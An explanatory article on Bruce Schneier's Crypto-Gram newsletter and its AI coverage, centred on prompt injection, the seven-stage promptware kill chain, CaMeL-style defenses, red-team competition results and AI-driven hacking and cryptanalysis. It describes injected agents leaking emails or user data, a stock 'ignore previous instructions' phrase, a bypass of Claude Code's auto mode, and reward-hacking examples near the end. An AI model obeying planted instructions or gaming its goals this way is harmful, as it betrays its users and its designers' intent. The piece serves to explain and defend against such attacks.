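# Crypto-Gram, Bruce Schneier's monthly security newsletter, and its coverage of AI

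## What is Crypto-Gram, and how did AI become one of its main subjects?

Crypto-Gram is a free email newsletter about security that the American cryptographer and writer Bruce Schneier has sent out on the 15th of every month since May 1998. For most of its history it had little to do with artificial intelligence, but nine of the twenty entries in the November 15, 2026 issue concern AI, going by the contents lists in Crypto-Gram (2026).

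Schneier made his name in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. When the newsletter began, he was president of Counterpane Systems, a five-person consulting firm. He had written the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and helped invent the ciphers Blowfish and Twofish. By 2001 he was chief technology officer of Counterpane Internet Security, which monitored its clients' networks for intruders. He has since moved toward public policy. *Crypto-Gram Issues by Year*, on his website Schneier on Security, describes him as a fellow and lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School and at the Munk School in Toronto, a board member of the digital-rights group EFF, and chief of security architecture at the software company Inrupt. The Vector Institute's *Bruce Schneier* also lists him as a visiting researcher at the institute, a Canadian center for AI research. His latest book, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025),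 written with Nathan Sanders, is about AI in politics and government.

Four terms come up constantly in the recent issues. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone misuse a system, and an *exploit* is a method of using that flaw. Schneier noted in the November 2025 *Crypto-Gram* that Apple now pays $2 million for an exploit that takes over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools repeatedly to carry out a task. The tools range from harmless ones, such as web search, to password crackers and network scanners, as in the Chinese espionage campaign that Schneier covered in the December 2025 *Crypto-Gram*, quoting the AI company Anthropic.

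### From cryptography newsletter to blog digest

The first issue was short and entirely about cryptography. In *Crypto-Gram* (1998), Schneier discussed a claim by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that its staff had invented public-key cryptography some years before academics did. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without any prior arrangement. He also summarized one of his own papers and described the US government's contest for a new encryption standard, which he likened to a demolition derby. That July he advertised the newsletter on a cryptographers' mailing list. In the announcement, *Security Newsletter from Bruce Schneier* (1998), he promised never to sell or rent the list of subscribers.

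Most of what is on record about Crypto-Gram's early years comes from Schneier's own account, *Crypto-Gram Tenth Anniversary Issue* (2008). He started the newsletter because books and magazine columns were too slow for the amount he had to say. At first he thought of charging for it, as other newsletters supported themselves on fees and he figured that a couple of hundred subscribers at about $150 each would keep his going. He no longer remembers why he dropped the plan, but he calls it easily his smartest decision about the newsletter, since hardly anyone would have read it at that price.

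In October 1998 Schneier began a column called The Doghouse that made fun of "snake-oil" security products. Some of the companies sent him legal threats. By December he was also printing letters from readers, especially those who disagreed with him, and he found that the best defense against the threats was to print them as letters too, though his lawyers always advised against it. Companies occasionally filed court papers, but by his account no dispute went any further.

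After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Schneier wrote something short for the regular September issue, found that he couldn't stop, and sent out a special issue two weeks later. At the top of that issue, he asked readers to distribute it widely (*Crypto-Gram*, 2001), and they did. He remembers the result as his first big burst of new subscribers, but the burst is hard to see in his yearly totals. The list grew by about 12,200 in the year to May 2002, compared with 12,000 the year before. Growth slowed to about 8,300 the following year, so the special issue may have offset a slowdown that had already begun.

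The same totals are the only firm figures for circulation over time. Crypto-Gram had 457 subscribers by the end of its first day, 15,964 in May 1999 and 98,618 in May 2008. It also has readers who don't subscribe, because people forward the newsletter, translate it and read it on the web. In a blog post titled *Crypto-Gram* (2005), Schneier claimed over 120,000 readers when the list held 83,835 addresses. In 2008 he estimated that there were about 25,000 readers beyond the mailing list. The latest figure, from Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*, is over 250,000 readers for the newsletter and the blog combined. Because it includes blog readers and people who don't subscribe, it doesn't show how much the mailing list has grown since 2008.

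Schneier started the blog in October 2004. He had noticed that others were commenting on security stories faster than he could, and that by the time an issue came out, people had already linked to someone else. Several people told him that blogs were the future, but he was skeptical and liked emailing the newsletter directly to readers. So he surveyed 400 subscribers, 200 chosen at random and 200 who had joined within the past month, and eventually decided to publish both a blog and the newsletter.

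At first the blog, Schneier on Security, was Crypto-Gram in daily installments, but within months, by May 2005, everything appeared on the blog first. Schneier often revised the longer essays before they went into the newsletter, using new information and readers' comments. At that point Crypto-Gram still had about ten times as many readers as the blog. In 2008 he called the blog "primary" and said that on the 15th of each month he reworked the previous month's posts into the newsletter. Schneier's *Crypto-Gram Newsletter* page now describes the newsletter as a monthly digest of the blog.

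### What a reader gets

The entries in a single issue now vary widely in length and seriousness. The November 2025 issue has 25 entries. One is a long essay on the security of AI agents that Schneier wrote with Barath Raghavan, first published in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The next entry is about the new cybersecurity badge from Scouting America, formerly the Boy Scouts. Schneier says the badge looks good and he wants one. Many other entries consist of a passage from a news story or research abstract, followed by a line or two of opinion.

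A link with a one-line comment shows little about Schneier's views beyond the fact that he found something worth reading. The essays contain worked-out positions, but many of those on AI have two authors. In 2008 he could still boast that he had written the whole newsletter himself, with no guest columns. The May 2024 issue includes an essay he wrote with Judith Donath, first published in *The Atlantic*, on how companies will try to influence what chatbots tell people about their brands. The December 2025 issue has one he wrote with Sanders, from *The Fulcrum*, on AI in election campaigns.

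One advantage of the delay of up to a month is that newsletter subscribers can get an item and its correction together, without having to return to the blog. On April 15, 2024, Schneier blogged about a paper describing a new quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten encryption built on lattices, the mathematical structures behind many of the codes meant to withstand quantum computers. He warned that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Five days later he added that it contained a significant error and that its author had in effect withdrawn the main claim. Subscribers received both the item and the correction in May.

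### How Schneier reasons about security

Schneier usually looks past the technology to the people who run it, attack it and pay for it. He did this as early as the first issue, where he argued that GCHQ's mathematicians had discovered public-key cryptography without understanding what it was good for because of the institution they served. An army hands out keys down the chain of command, and its soldiers seldom need to exchange secrets with strangers, but businesses and private citizens need to do so all the time.

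The March 2001 issue is a fuller example. The FBI had just announced that Eastern European hackers had broken into at least 40 companies' websites and stolen credit card numbers. The hackers had used known vulnerabilities for which patches (software updates that close a flaw) already existed. Security professionals tended to blame the administrators who hadn't installed them. Schneier, in *CRYPTO-GRAM* (2001), compared this to blaming the victim of a mugging. One alert service had listed 19 new patches in the first week of March, an average week. Some patches require an administrator to take a critical system offline, and some break other software. An administrator who installed every patch would still be exposed to flaws that nobody had reported yet.

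Schneier concluded that security that depends on patching is fragile, and that good security has to survive mistakes. He wrote that if a house has enough motion sensors and pressure plates, they will catch a burglar no matter how the burglar got in. The equivalent for a network is constant monitoring.

Counterpane sold monitoring, and Schneier himself acknowledged in a note under the essay that readers accused him of advertising whenever he wrote favorably about the company. He answered that he had reached his view during years of consulting, as he watched one product after another fail, and had then built the business on it. Outsiders can't check whether the view came before the business, but the argument against relying on patches doesn't depend on who profits from monitoring.

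A second essay in that issue is about incentives. Building owners install sprinklers because insurers and building codes require them, and Schneier expected insurance to improve computer security in a similar way. Once insurers priced the risk of hacking, a finance chief who could halve the company's premium by getting rid of its insecure operating systems would do so, and the makers of shoddy software would lose sales. People at conferences objected that nobody could calculate such premiums. He replied that insurers already covered satellite launches and the palate of a famous wine critic.

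Schneier overreaches once in the essay, when he calls a properly insured network "immune to the effects of hacking." Insurance can repay the network's owner, but it doesn't help customers whose card numbers were stolen. His more modest underlying claim, which he has held ever since, is that companies fix security when insecurity costs them money. In May 2024, under an item on Microsoft's weak incentives to improve its security, he added that breaking up the technology monopolies would be among the best things anyone could do for cybersecurity.

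In the anniversary issue, Schneier described his career as "a progression from the specific to the general," and said that the newsletter had followed the same path. It began with cryptography and moved on to computers and networks. After 2001 it expanded to terrorism, airplanes, identity cards and voting machines, and later to the economics and psychology of security. The line under the title changed from commentary on "cryptography and computer security" in 1998 to commentary on "security: computer and otherwise" today. This scope was already wide enough to include AI. Schneier and Raghavan wrote in 2025 that AI had arrived in every technology product, seemingly overnight, and attackers can misuse every one of those products.

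### Counting the AI entries

The contents lists show when Crypto-Gram turned to AI. The table below counts an entry only if its title names AI, machine learning, language models, a particular AI lab or product, or prompt injection (an attack on language models). Titles about facial recognition, deepfakes or driverless cars do not count unless they also mention AI. The totals include the list of speaking engagements, where an issue has one.

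| Year | May issue | November issue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| 2022 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| 2023 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| 2024 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| 2025 | 5 of 21 (24%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| 2026 | 7 of 23 (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

In the November issues alone, AI's share of entries appears to climb steadily. In the May issues, it appears to jump in the spring of 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and change little after that. Each issue has so few entries that one or two titles can change its percentage considerably. The November 2023 count of three, for instance, would be two without Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. Still, in both columns the share is below a tenth before 2023 and roughly a quarter or more from 2024 on. The high figure for November 2026 is not a one-off, since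 15 of the 31 entries in that year's August issue meet the same rule.

Counting titles probably understates the change, because the long essays in recent issues are often about AI. A count gives the essay on AI agents the same weight as the item on the scouting badge.

The kind of AI story Crypto-Gram covers has also changed. The one qualifying entry of November 2021 is about using machine learning to guess PINs from video (Crypto-Gram, 2021). The one from a year later is about an attack that secretly slants a language model's output toward a point of view (Crypto-Gram, 2022). Both are traditional security stories, with AI as the attacker's tool in the first and the target in the second. The following month, Schneier wrote about a widely discussed new chatbot under the heading "Obligatory ChatGPT Post."

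Politics became prominent in Crypto-Gram (2023), where two of the three AI titles in November are about election rules and the future of democracy. The November entries in Crypto-Gram (2024) include AI systems that discover vulnerabilities and ways to subvert AI systems that write code. By Crypto-Gram (2025), the AI coverage had expanded to forged receipts and the design of bioweapons. Entries about AI agents that do damage on their own first appeared in 2026, including a timeline of a cyberattack by OpenAI's agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI is now also part of the newsletter's coverage of cryptography, its original subject, with entries in September and October 2026 on language models that solved historical ciphers, including a message from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War.

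Schneier ran an item on prompt injection in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and has returned to the topic every year since.

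## Why does Schneier think language models cannot be made secure?

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a language model is only supposed to process, such as an email or a web page, and the model carries them out. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (May 2024), Schneier traces the problem back to the telephone network. In the 1960s, people could get free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into them. The phone hacker John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but the telephone switch still accepted commands from the same line that carried callers' voices. The trick stopped working only after Signaling System 7, a standard introduced in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel.

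A language model has one channel too. The developer's rules, the user's request and the email the user wants summarized all reach it as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in its design makes it follow instructions in some tokens and ignore those in others. Schneier gives the example of an email assistant that forwards the user's most interesting emails to a stranger because an incoming email contains instructions to do so. Vendors can block a particular attack once they know about it, but he sees no way to block the whole class.

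*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) credits the software developer Simon Willison with identifying prompt injection in 2022 as an architectural flaw that filtering alone would not fix. Schneier adds an explanation of why language models can't use AT&T's remedy of separating voices from commands. AT&T lost nothing by doing so, but people use a language model because what it reads changes what it does, so a model that ignored everything in its data would be useless. Still, in 2024 he expected that some AI researcher would one day work out how to separate data from commands.

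### The drive-through worker

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, posted in January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan ask the reader to imagine working at a drive-through restaurant. A customer orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, and they try to explain why a language model might comply.

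Schneier and Raghavan argue that people have several layers of defense. Instinct helps them judge tone, motive and risk, and they remember who has cheated them before. Their employer has trained them in procedures and told them whom to ask when a request is unusual. They also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels off. A model has only text to work from. It can output that a fast-food worker shouldn't give away the cash, but it can't distinguish serving real customers from answering a hypothetical question about someone who does. Developers have also trained it to give an answer where a person would admit to being unsure, and to please whoever is asking. Schneier and Raghavan regard these last two weaknesses as training choices, so vendors could presumably address them.

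They admit that people get conned too. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. So models differ from people only in degree. Such a con takes time and skill, but by their account models are fooled by flattery and false urgency that wouldn't work on a third-grader.

### Integrity and the trilemma

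In the 2025 essay, Raghavan and Schneier analyze the problem using the steps of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. An AI agent repeats these four steps until it finishes its task, and an attacker can corrupt each of them.

When it observes, the agent reads web pages and messages that an attacker may have written, and it cannot authenticate them. It orients itself using what it learned in training, and someone may have planted false or booby-trapped material in the training data months earlier. Its decisions can go wrong if an attacker has tampered with its later fine-tuning or if its developers rewarded the wrong thing. It then acts through tools, relying on whatever the earlier steps produced, and a dishonest description of a tool can make a routine database query leak data. Boyd's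 pilots tried to go through the loop faster than the enemy, but speed doesn't help an agent when its adversary supplies the observations.

Raghavan and Schneier classify all of these as failures of *integrity*. Security engineers traditionally want three things from a system. Confidentiality keeps data from people who shouldn't see it, availability keeps the system running, and integrity keeps its data and processing correct. In a recorded talk, *Integrity in a World of AI*, Schneier calls integrity the most elusive of the three. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier (2025) gives the example of an integrity failure in which a murderer deletes an allergy from a patient's medical record. He also counts honest mistakes and systems that don't guarantee accuracy as integrity failures. He tells anyone building an AI system that integrity is their "biggest security problem," and he doesn't think an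 agent can be trustworthy without it.

The email assistant shows why. The user loses confidentiality because a stranger gets the emails, but the leak happens only because the stranger first corrupted the assistant's instructions. Clive Robinson, a frequent commenter on the blog, objected that integrity properly means that data arrives unchanged, so even garbage can have integrity. By that definition, a malicious email has integrity if it arrives exactly as its author wrote it. The objection shows how much Schneier has broadened the term, but it doesn't refute his argument, because the attack changes the agent's behavior for the worse.

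In the essay on the OODA loop, Raghavan and Schneier also describe what they call a security trilemma, in which an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast and smart agent can't verify what it reads. A smart and secure one has to check everything slowly because, they say, AI can't do the checking. A fast and secure one must have limited abilities. They recommend this last kind for the drive-through, with a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager.

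They assert the trilemma more than they demonstrate it. They spend about a sentence on each pair, and they neither define the three qualities precisely enough to measure nor show that every possible design must give one up. Their case for the second pair depends entirely on the premise that AI can't check AI, which some vendors now dispute. By January 2026 they had softened the claim, writing that users of agents "probably" face such a choice.

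### Promptware

If attackers will get in anyway, defenders need to consider what they can do once inside. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay from February, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as the first step in a longer attack. *Promptware* is their word for prompts that work like malicious software. A *kill chain* is the sequence of steps in an attack, and a defender can try to stop the attack at any step.

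Their chain has seven stages. Attackers first get their text in front of the model (initial access) and then past its safety training (privilege escalation). The text may prompt the model to reveal which files and services it can reach (reconnaissance), be saved in the system's memory or stored documents so that it returns in later sessions (persistence), and make the system fetch new instructions from the internet (command and control). It may spread to other applications, devices or people (lateral movement). In the last stage, the attackers achieve their goal, such as stealing data or money (actions on objective). An attack can skip stages. In one demonstration, researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google Assistant open Zoom and secretly stream video of the user, without any reconnaissance or command and control.

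Schneier and his co-authors advise defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to limit what they can do afterward. A restaurant manager following this advice would assume that some customer will eventually talk a worker into opening the cash drawer, and would keep little money in it.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, including Schneier, 2026), the research paper behind the essay of the same short title, examines 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 went through more than three stages. In the paper's table, 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 went through four or more, a total of 22, although the abstract gives the figure as at least 21. No attack went through more than five.

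The trend holds within this collection, but the collection consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to publish something more elaborate than last year's attack. The counts are therefore better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they usually do. Brodt and colleagues' review of defenses is also less encouraging than the essay's advice. They found no defense aimed at reconnaissance and only three each against lateral movement and command and control. Every measure that prevents an attack, rather than just making it less likely, made the system considerably less usable.

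### How sure is he?

Schneier sounds more certain in some pieces than in others. In October 2025 he and Raghavan wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs." In their drive-through essay of January 2026 they called it "an unsolvable problem," but in the next paragraph they wrote that they "honestly don't know" whether anyone can build a model that is immune to it and takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel. In February, he and his promptware co-authors said only that nobody can fix it in current LLM technology.

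Apart from the flat "unsolvable," these statements are compatible. The position they share is that today's models can't be made immune and nobody knows whether future ones can be. That is narrower than the drive-through essay's most quotable sentence suggests, and easier to defend.

Research published in mid-2026 supports the first half of it. Developers label the parts of a model's input with tags marking the system's rules, the user's words and so on. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell looked inside several models and found that they rely more on the style of the text than on these tags to identify who is speaking. Willison reported on his blog in June that rewriting the attacks in the researchers' dataset so that they no longer imitated the expected style cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would hardly notice the difference.

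Ye told *MIT Technology Review* there was "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable," according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. The experiments show how certain existing models tell roles apart, but they don't show that no amount of training could fix the problem.

### Defenses built around the model

Perhaps the model doesn't need to be immune. Raghavan and Schneier wrote that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations." A reader called A Nonny Bunny replied under the post that, if so, no system that depends on people could be reliable. But shops and hospitals depend on people and are mostly reliable.

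The reader is right about the general principle, and the same essay contains a counterexample in which engineers used replication and decentralization to keep computer systems available when parts failed. But replication works best when parts fail independently, and text that successfully attacks one copy of a model is likely to work on the others. The more promising approach is to surround the model with ordinary software that never follows instructions in text.

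Google DeepMind's CaMeL, announced in 2025, does this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no access to tools. Conventional software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Because the address came from an email, the software won't send anything to it unless the address is on a trusted list or the user approves. Malicious text in the email might still produce a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.

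In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (April 2025), Schneier called CaMeL "an important advance." Six months later, he and Raghavan dismissed using separate models, arguing that this doubles the attack surface. They didn't mention CaMeL, and the objection doesn't really apply to it, because its security comes from the program between the models.

CaMeL's designers say that it does not fully solve the problem. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules about what data may go where, and users who have to approve too many actions start approving everything. CaMeL can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three agents CaMeL's protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the first two agents. But the coordinating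 agent pasted the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider as well as the colleague. The researchers propose passing untrusted data between agents on a separate channel, much as Signaling System 7 separated control signals from voice in telephone networks.

They tested both versions on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extended version. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target might succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks.

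The same experiments give the best available measure of the trade-off in the trilemma. On 112 workplace tasks with no attacker present, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. These figures don't measure speed, but they show that security does reduce ability somewhat, as Raghavan and Schneier say. The loss appears to shrink as models improve, though, which one wouldn't expect from a rule of "pick any two".

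A simpler defense is to restrict what the agent can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers who recommend designs that prevent agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits the network requests through which a hijacked chatbot could send out private data. It doesn't stop the injection itself, so it follows Schneier's advice to assume that attackers will get in. OpenAI's security chief said that it isn't meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect users robustly against a determined attacker.

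### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Of all attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

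Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But a per-attempt rate understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and in 24 of 37 scenarios nobody beat Opus 4.5. Still, successes against every model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

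Newer models have resisted attacks better. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack its programming agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode," where a second model reviews each action before it runs. Willison reports that all 720 attempts against three recent Claude models failed, in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI email assistant, and all 6,000 attempts failed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a third-grader could outwit a model.

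These results don't establish immunity. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those tested. Willison had argued the year before that in application security "99% is a failing grade," because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

Less than three weeks after Willison wrote about the 720 attempts, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that tricked the agent into running a malicious file. By Rehberger's account, it worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out that this wasn't prompt injection in the classic sense, because the model never obeyed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed. The perfect score against prompt injection therefore still stands, but the agent was not secure. Rehberger and Willison both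 recommend running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without passwords or unrestricted network access.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with people, who did worse than the drive-through worker example would suggest. It recruited 1,053 paid testers to approve an agent's actions and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. The experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to con artists, but it does show that the interruption reflex often fails in someone who has to click "OK" all day.

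When a reader asked in 2024 whether anyone could trust a human assistant who can be tricked, Schneier answered that it matters both how often people and AI make mistakes and whether they make the same kinds. The competition suggests that one difference is how easily an attack can be reused. A single attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine different models, whereas the man who telephoned the restaurants had to win over each manager separately.

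## What does Schneier say about AI hackers, and does he think AI could be catastrophic?

Schneier thinks prompt injection, a way for people to hack AI, matters less than what happens when AI does the hacking. He first wrote about AI hackers in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an April 2021 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, and developed the idea in his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). He says it was mostly science fiction then, "but not stupid science fiction." He argues that AI hacking is now starting to happen in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), the essay version of his August talk at the hacker convention DEF CON.

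### Hacking the tax code

Schneier uses *hack* for anything that a system's rules permit but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. His standard example is the tax code. He treats it as a kind of program because it calculates an amount owed from facts about a person or company, and like any program it has mistakes. An error in the 2017 US tax law made military death benefits count as earned income, and bereaved families received unexpected bills. That was only a bug, because nobody could use it to pay less. A tax loophole is a vulnerability, the avoidance scheme that uses it is an exploit, and the hackers are accountants and attorneys.

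One famous exploit, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich," let American technology companies shelter profits by passing them through subsidiaries in Ireland and the Netherlands. It was legal and depended on how several countries' laws interacted. Finding such a scheme means searching thousands of pages of dull text for odd combinations of rules, which a computer might do much better than a team of accountants.

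Schneier calls many things hacks, including the curved hockey stick, the filibuster and gerrymandering. He admits that the definition is subjective. When legislators deliberately write a tax break for a favored industry, for example, whether it counts as a hack depends on whose intentions matter.

In *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier argued that AI would change the speed, scale, scope and sophistication of hacking. An AI that read all the world's tax codes might find hundreds of loopholes at once, while a legislature can take years to close one. In 2021 he called for government that can respond much faster. He also suggested running the same kind of AI on a draft law, so that its loopholes would at least be public before the vote.

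The best evidence that AI can do this comes from software, where a program can check within seconds whether an exploit works. An audit or court ruling that shows whether a tax scheme works may take years. AI may therefore learn to hack laws more slowly than it learned to hack code.

### People who hack with AI

Schneier distinguishes the danger that someone tells an AI to find and exploit loopholes from the danger that an AI exploits one without being asked while doing something else. Crypto-Gram reports far more on the first.

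Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023) opens with what was then still a novelty, a contest at DEF CON in 2016 in which computers hacked one another without human help. In October 2025, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Schneier argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents could link the stages of an attack by themselves. One of their examples was XBOW, an AI system that had topped the US leaderboard on HackerOne, where companies reward people who report vulnerabilities. XBOW had submitted more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months.

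In the espionage campaign covered in the December 2025 Crypto-Gram, attackers used the same abilities. They used Anthropic's programming agent to target roughly thirty organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believes the hackers worked for the Chinese state, and it estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company offered it only to selected organizations, so they could scan and fix their own software. Mythos appears in six titles in the April and May issues of Schneier's newsletter. One refers to the 271 zero-days (flaws previously unknown to a program's makers) that Mythos found in the Firefox browser.

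Schneier accepted that the announcement contained "an essential truth" but distrusted how Anthropic presented it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Mythos was also very expensive to run, so he suspected that Anthropic was presenting a practical necessity as a principled choice and raising its own valuation at the same time.

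His best point is the one about GPT-5.5, because holding back one model does little if attackers can buy an equally capable one. The Aisle result is weaker evidence, since finding a known flaw again is easier than discovering it. A commercial motive might explain the publicity, but it doesn't affect whether the 271 flaws were real.

In 2021 Schneier expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, because a software company could run the AI on its own code and fix the flaws it found before release. He expected a dangerous period first, while old software that nobody patches was still in use. In their 2025 essay, Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagined networks that continually find and repair their own flaws.

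The news since then fits the dangerous period Schneier forecast. In *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026), he shared a summary of cases Anthropic had detected, in which AI agents increasingly did the reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft while people chose the targets and reviewed the important results. According to Whittaker (2026), in *this week in security*, by early December Britain had confirmed that hackers used AI tools against its welfare and pensions department, and Canada had reported AI-enabled attacks across its government network. These tools are fast but noisy, so defenders have some chance of noticing them. Still, a wave of attacks would fit either a bad transition or a permanent gain for attackers, so it can't yet confirm the hopeful half of Schneier's forecast.

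### Codebreaking

Schneier is calmer about cryptography, his original field. AI had already found programmers' mistakes in encryption software, and in July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude could also find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves.

In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson reviewed the two main results. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. It cut the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so the attack takes about a million times less work than the designers intended, though it is still not practical. The other was an attack on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10. Aumasson saw no threat to AES and thought it significant that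 Mythos had found nothing stronger.

Matthew Green, another cryptographer, concluded in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack came from applying known tools much more thoroughly, not from exotic ideas. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Green thought the timing was good because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could test them properly first. Schneier, in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), called such results early but "something to watch."

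By October, Green feared that AI might become far better than people at breaking ciphers of every kind. Schneier disagreed in a short post, *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), writing that he has "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do." The three spare rounds of AES are an example. A commenter asked whether such a margin protects only against gradual improvements or also against an entirely new idea.

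Schneier gave a partial answer on November 30, as rumors of a breakthrough spread. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), he pointed out that a result can astonish cryptographers without letting anyone read real messages. He considered public-key systems more exposed to a superhuman mathematician than symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share a secret key. Public-key systems rest on tidy mathematical problems, while symmetric ciphers are mostly what he calls muddle, and designers can easily add more of it. Among public-key systems, he thought the new lattice-based ones were the easiest targets, because people have studied them least. He put RSA, from the 1970s, among the hardest and elliptic-curve systems somewhere in between.

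Two days later the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, much of which relies on lattices. Schneier wrote in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that this surprised him. He inferred from the agency's list of algorithms to check for that someone had broken elliptic-curve systems. He called the news "real and important" but not a reason to panic.

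On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

Green was right to expect AI to find serious flaws in cryptography that is in daily use, even though its designers over-engineered it. But Schneier's distinction allows for serious weaknesses that threaten nobody immediately. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the safety margin is left. They also didn't mention symmetric ciphers, about which Schneier is most confident.

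His ranking has held up less well. The weaknesses turned up outside the standards he considered less tested, although the companies also mentioned separate work by Anthropic on lattices. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that nobody had "cracked" encryption, as far as anyone knew, but that current systems would stay secure for less time than people had expected.

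### Genies

An AI can also hack without anyone asking it to. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for when an AI reaches its goal in a way its designers didn't want or intend. Schneier's DEF CON essay gives several examples that predate language models. In a soccer simulation, an AI learned to kick the ball out of bounds, because the opposing goalkeeper then had to leave the goal to throw it back in. A robot vacuum that was supposed to stop bumping into things learned to drive backward, because it had no sensors at the back.

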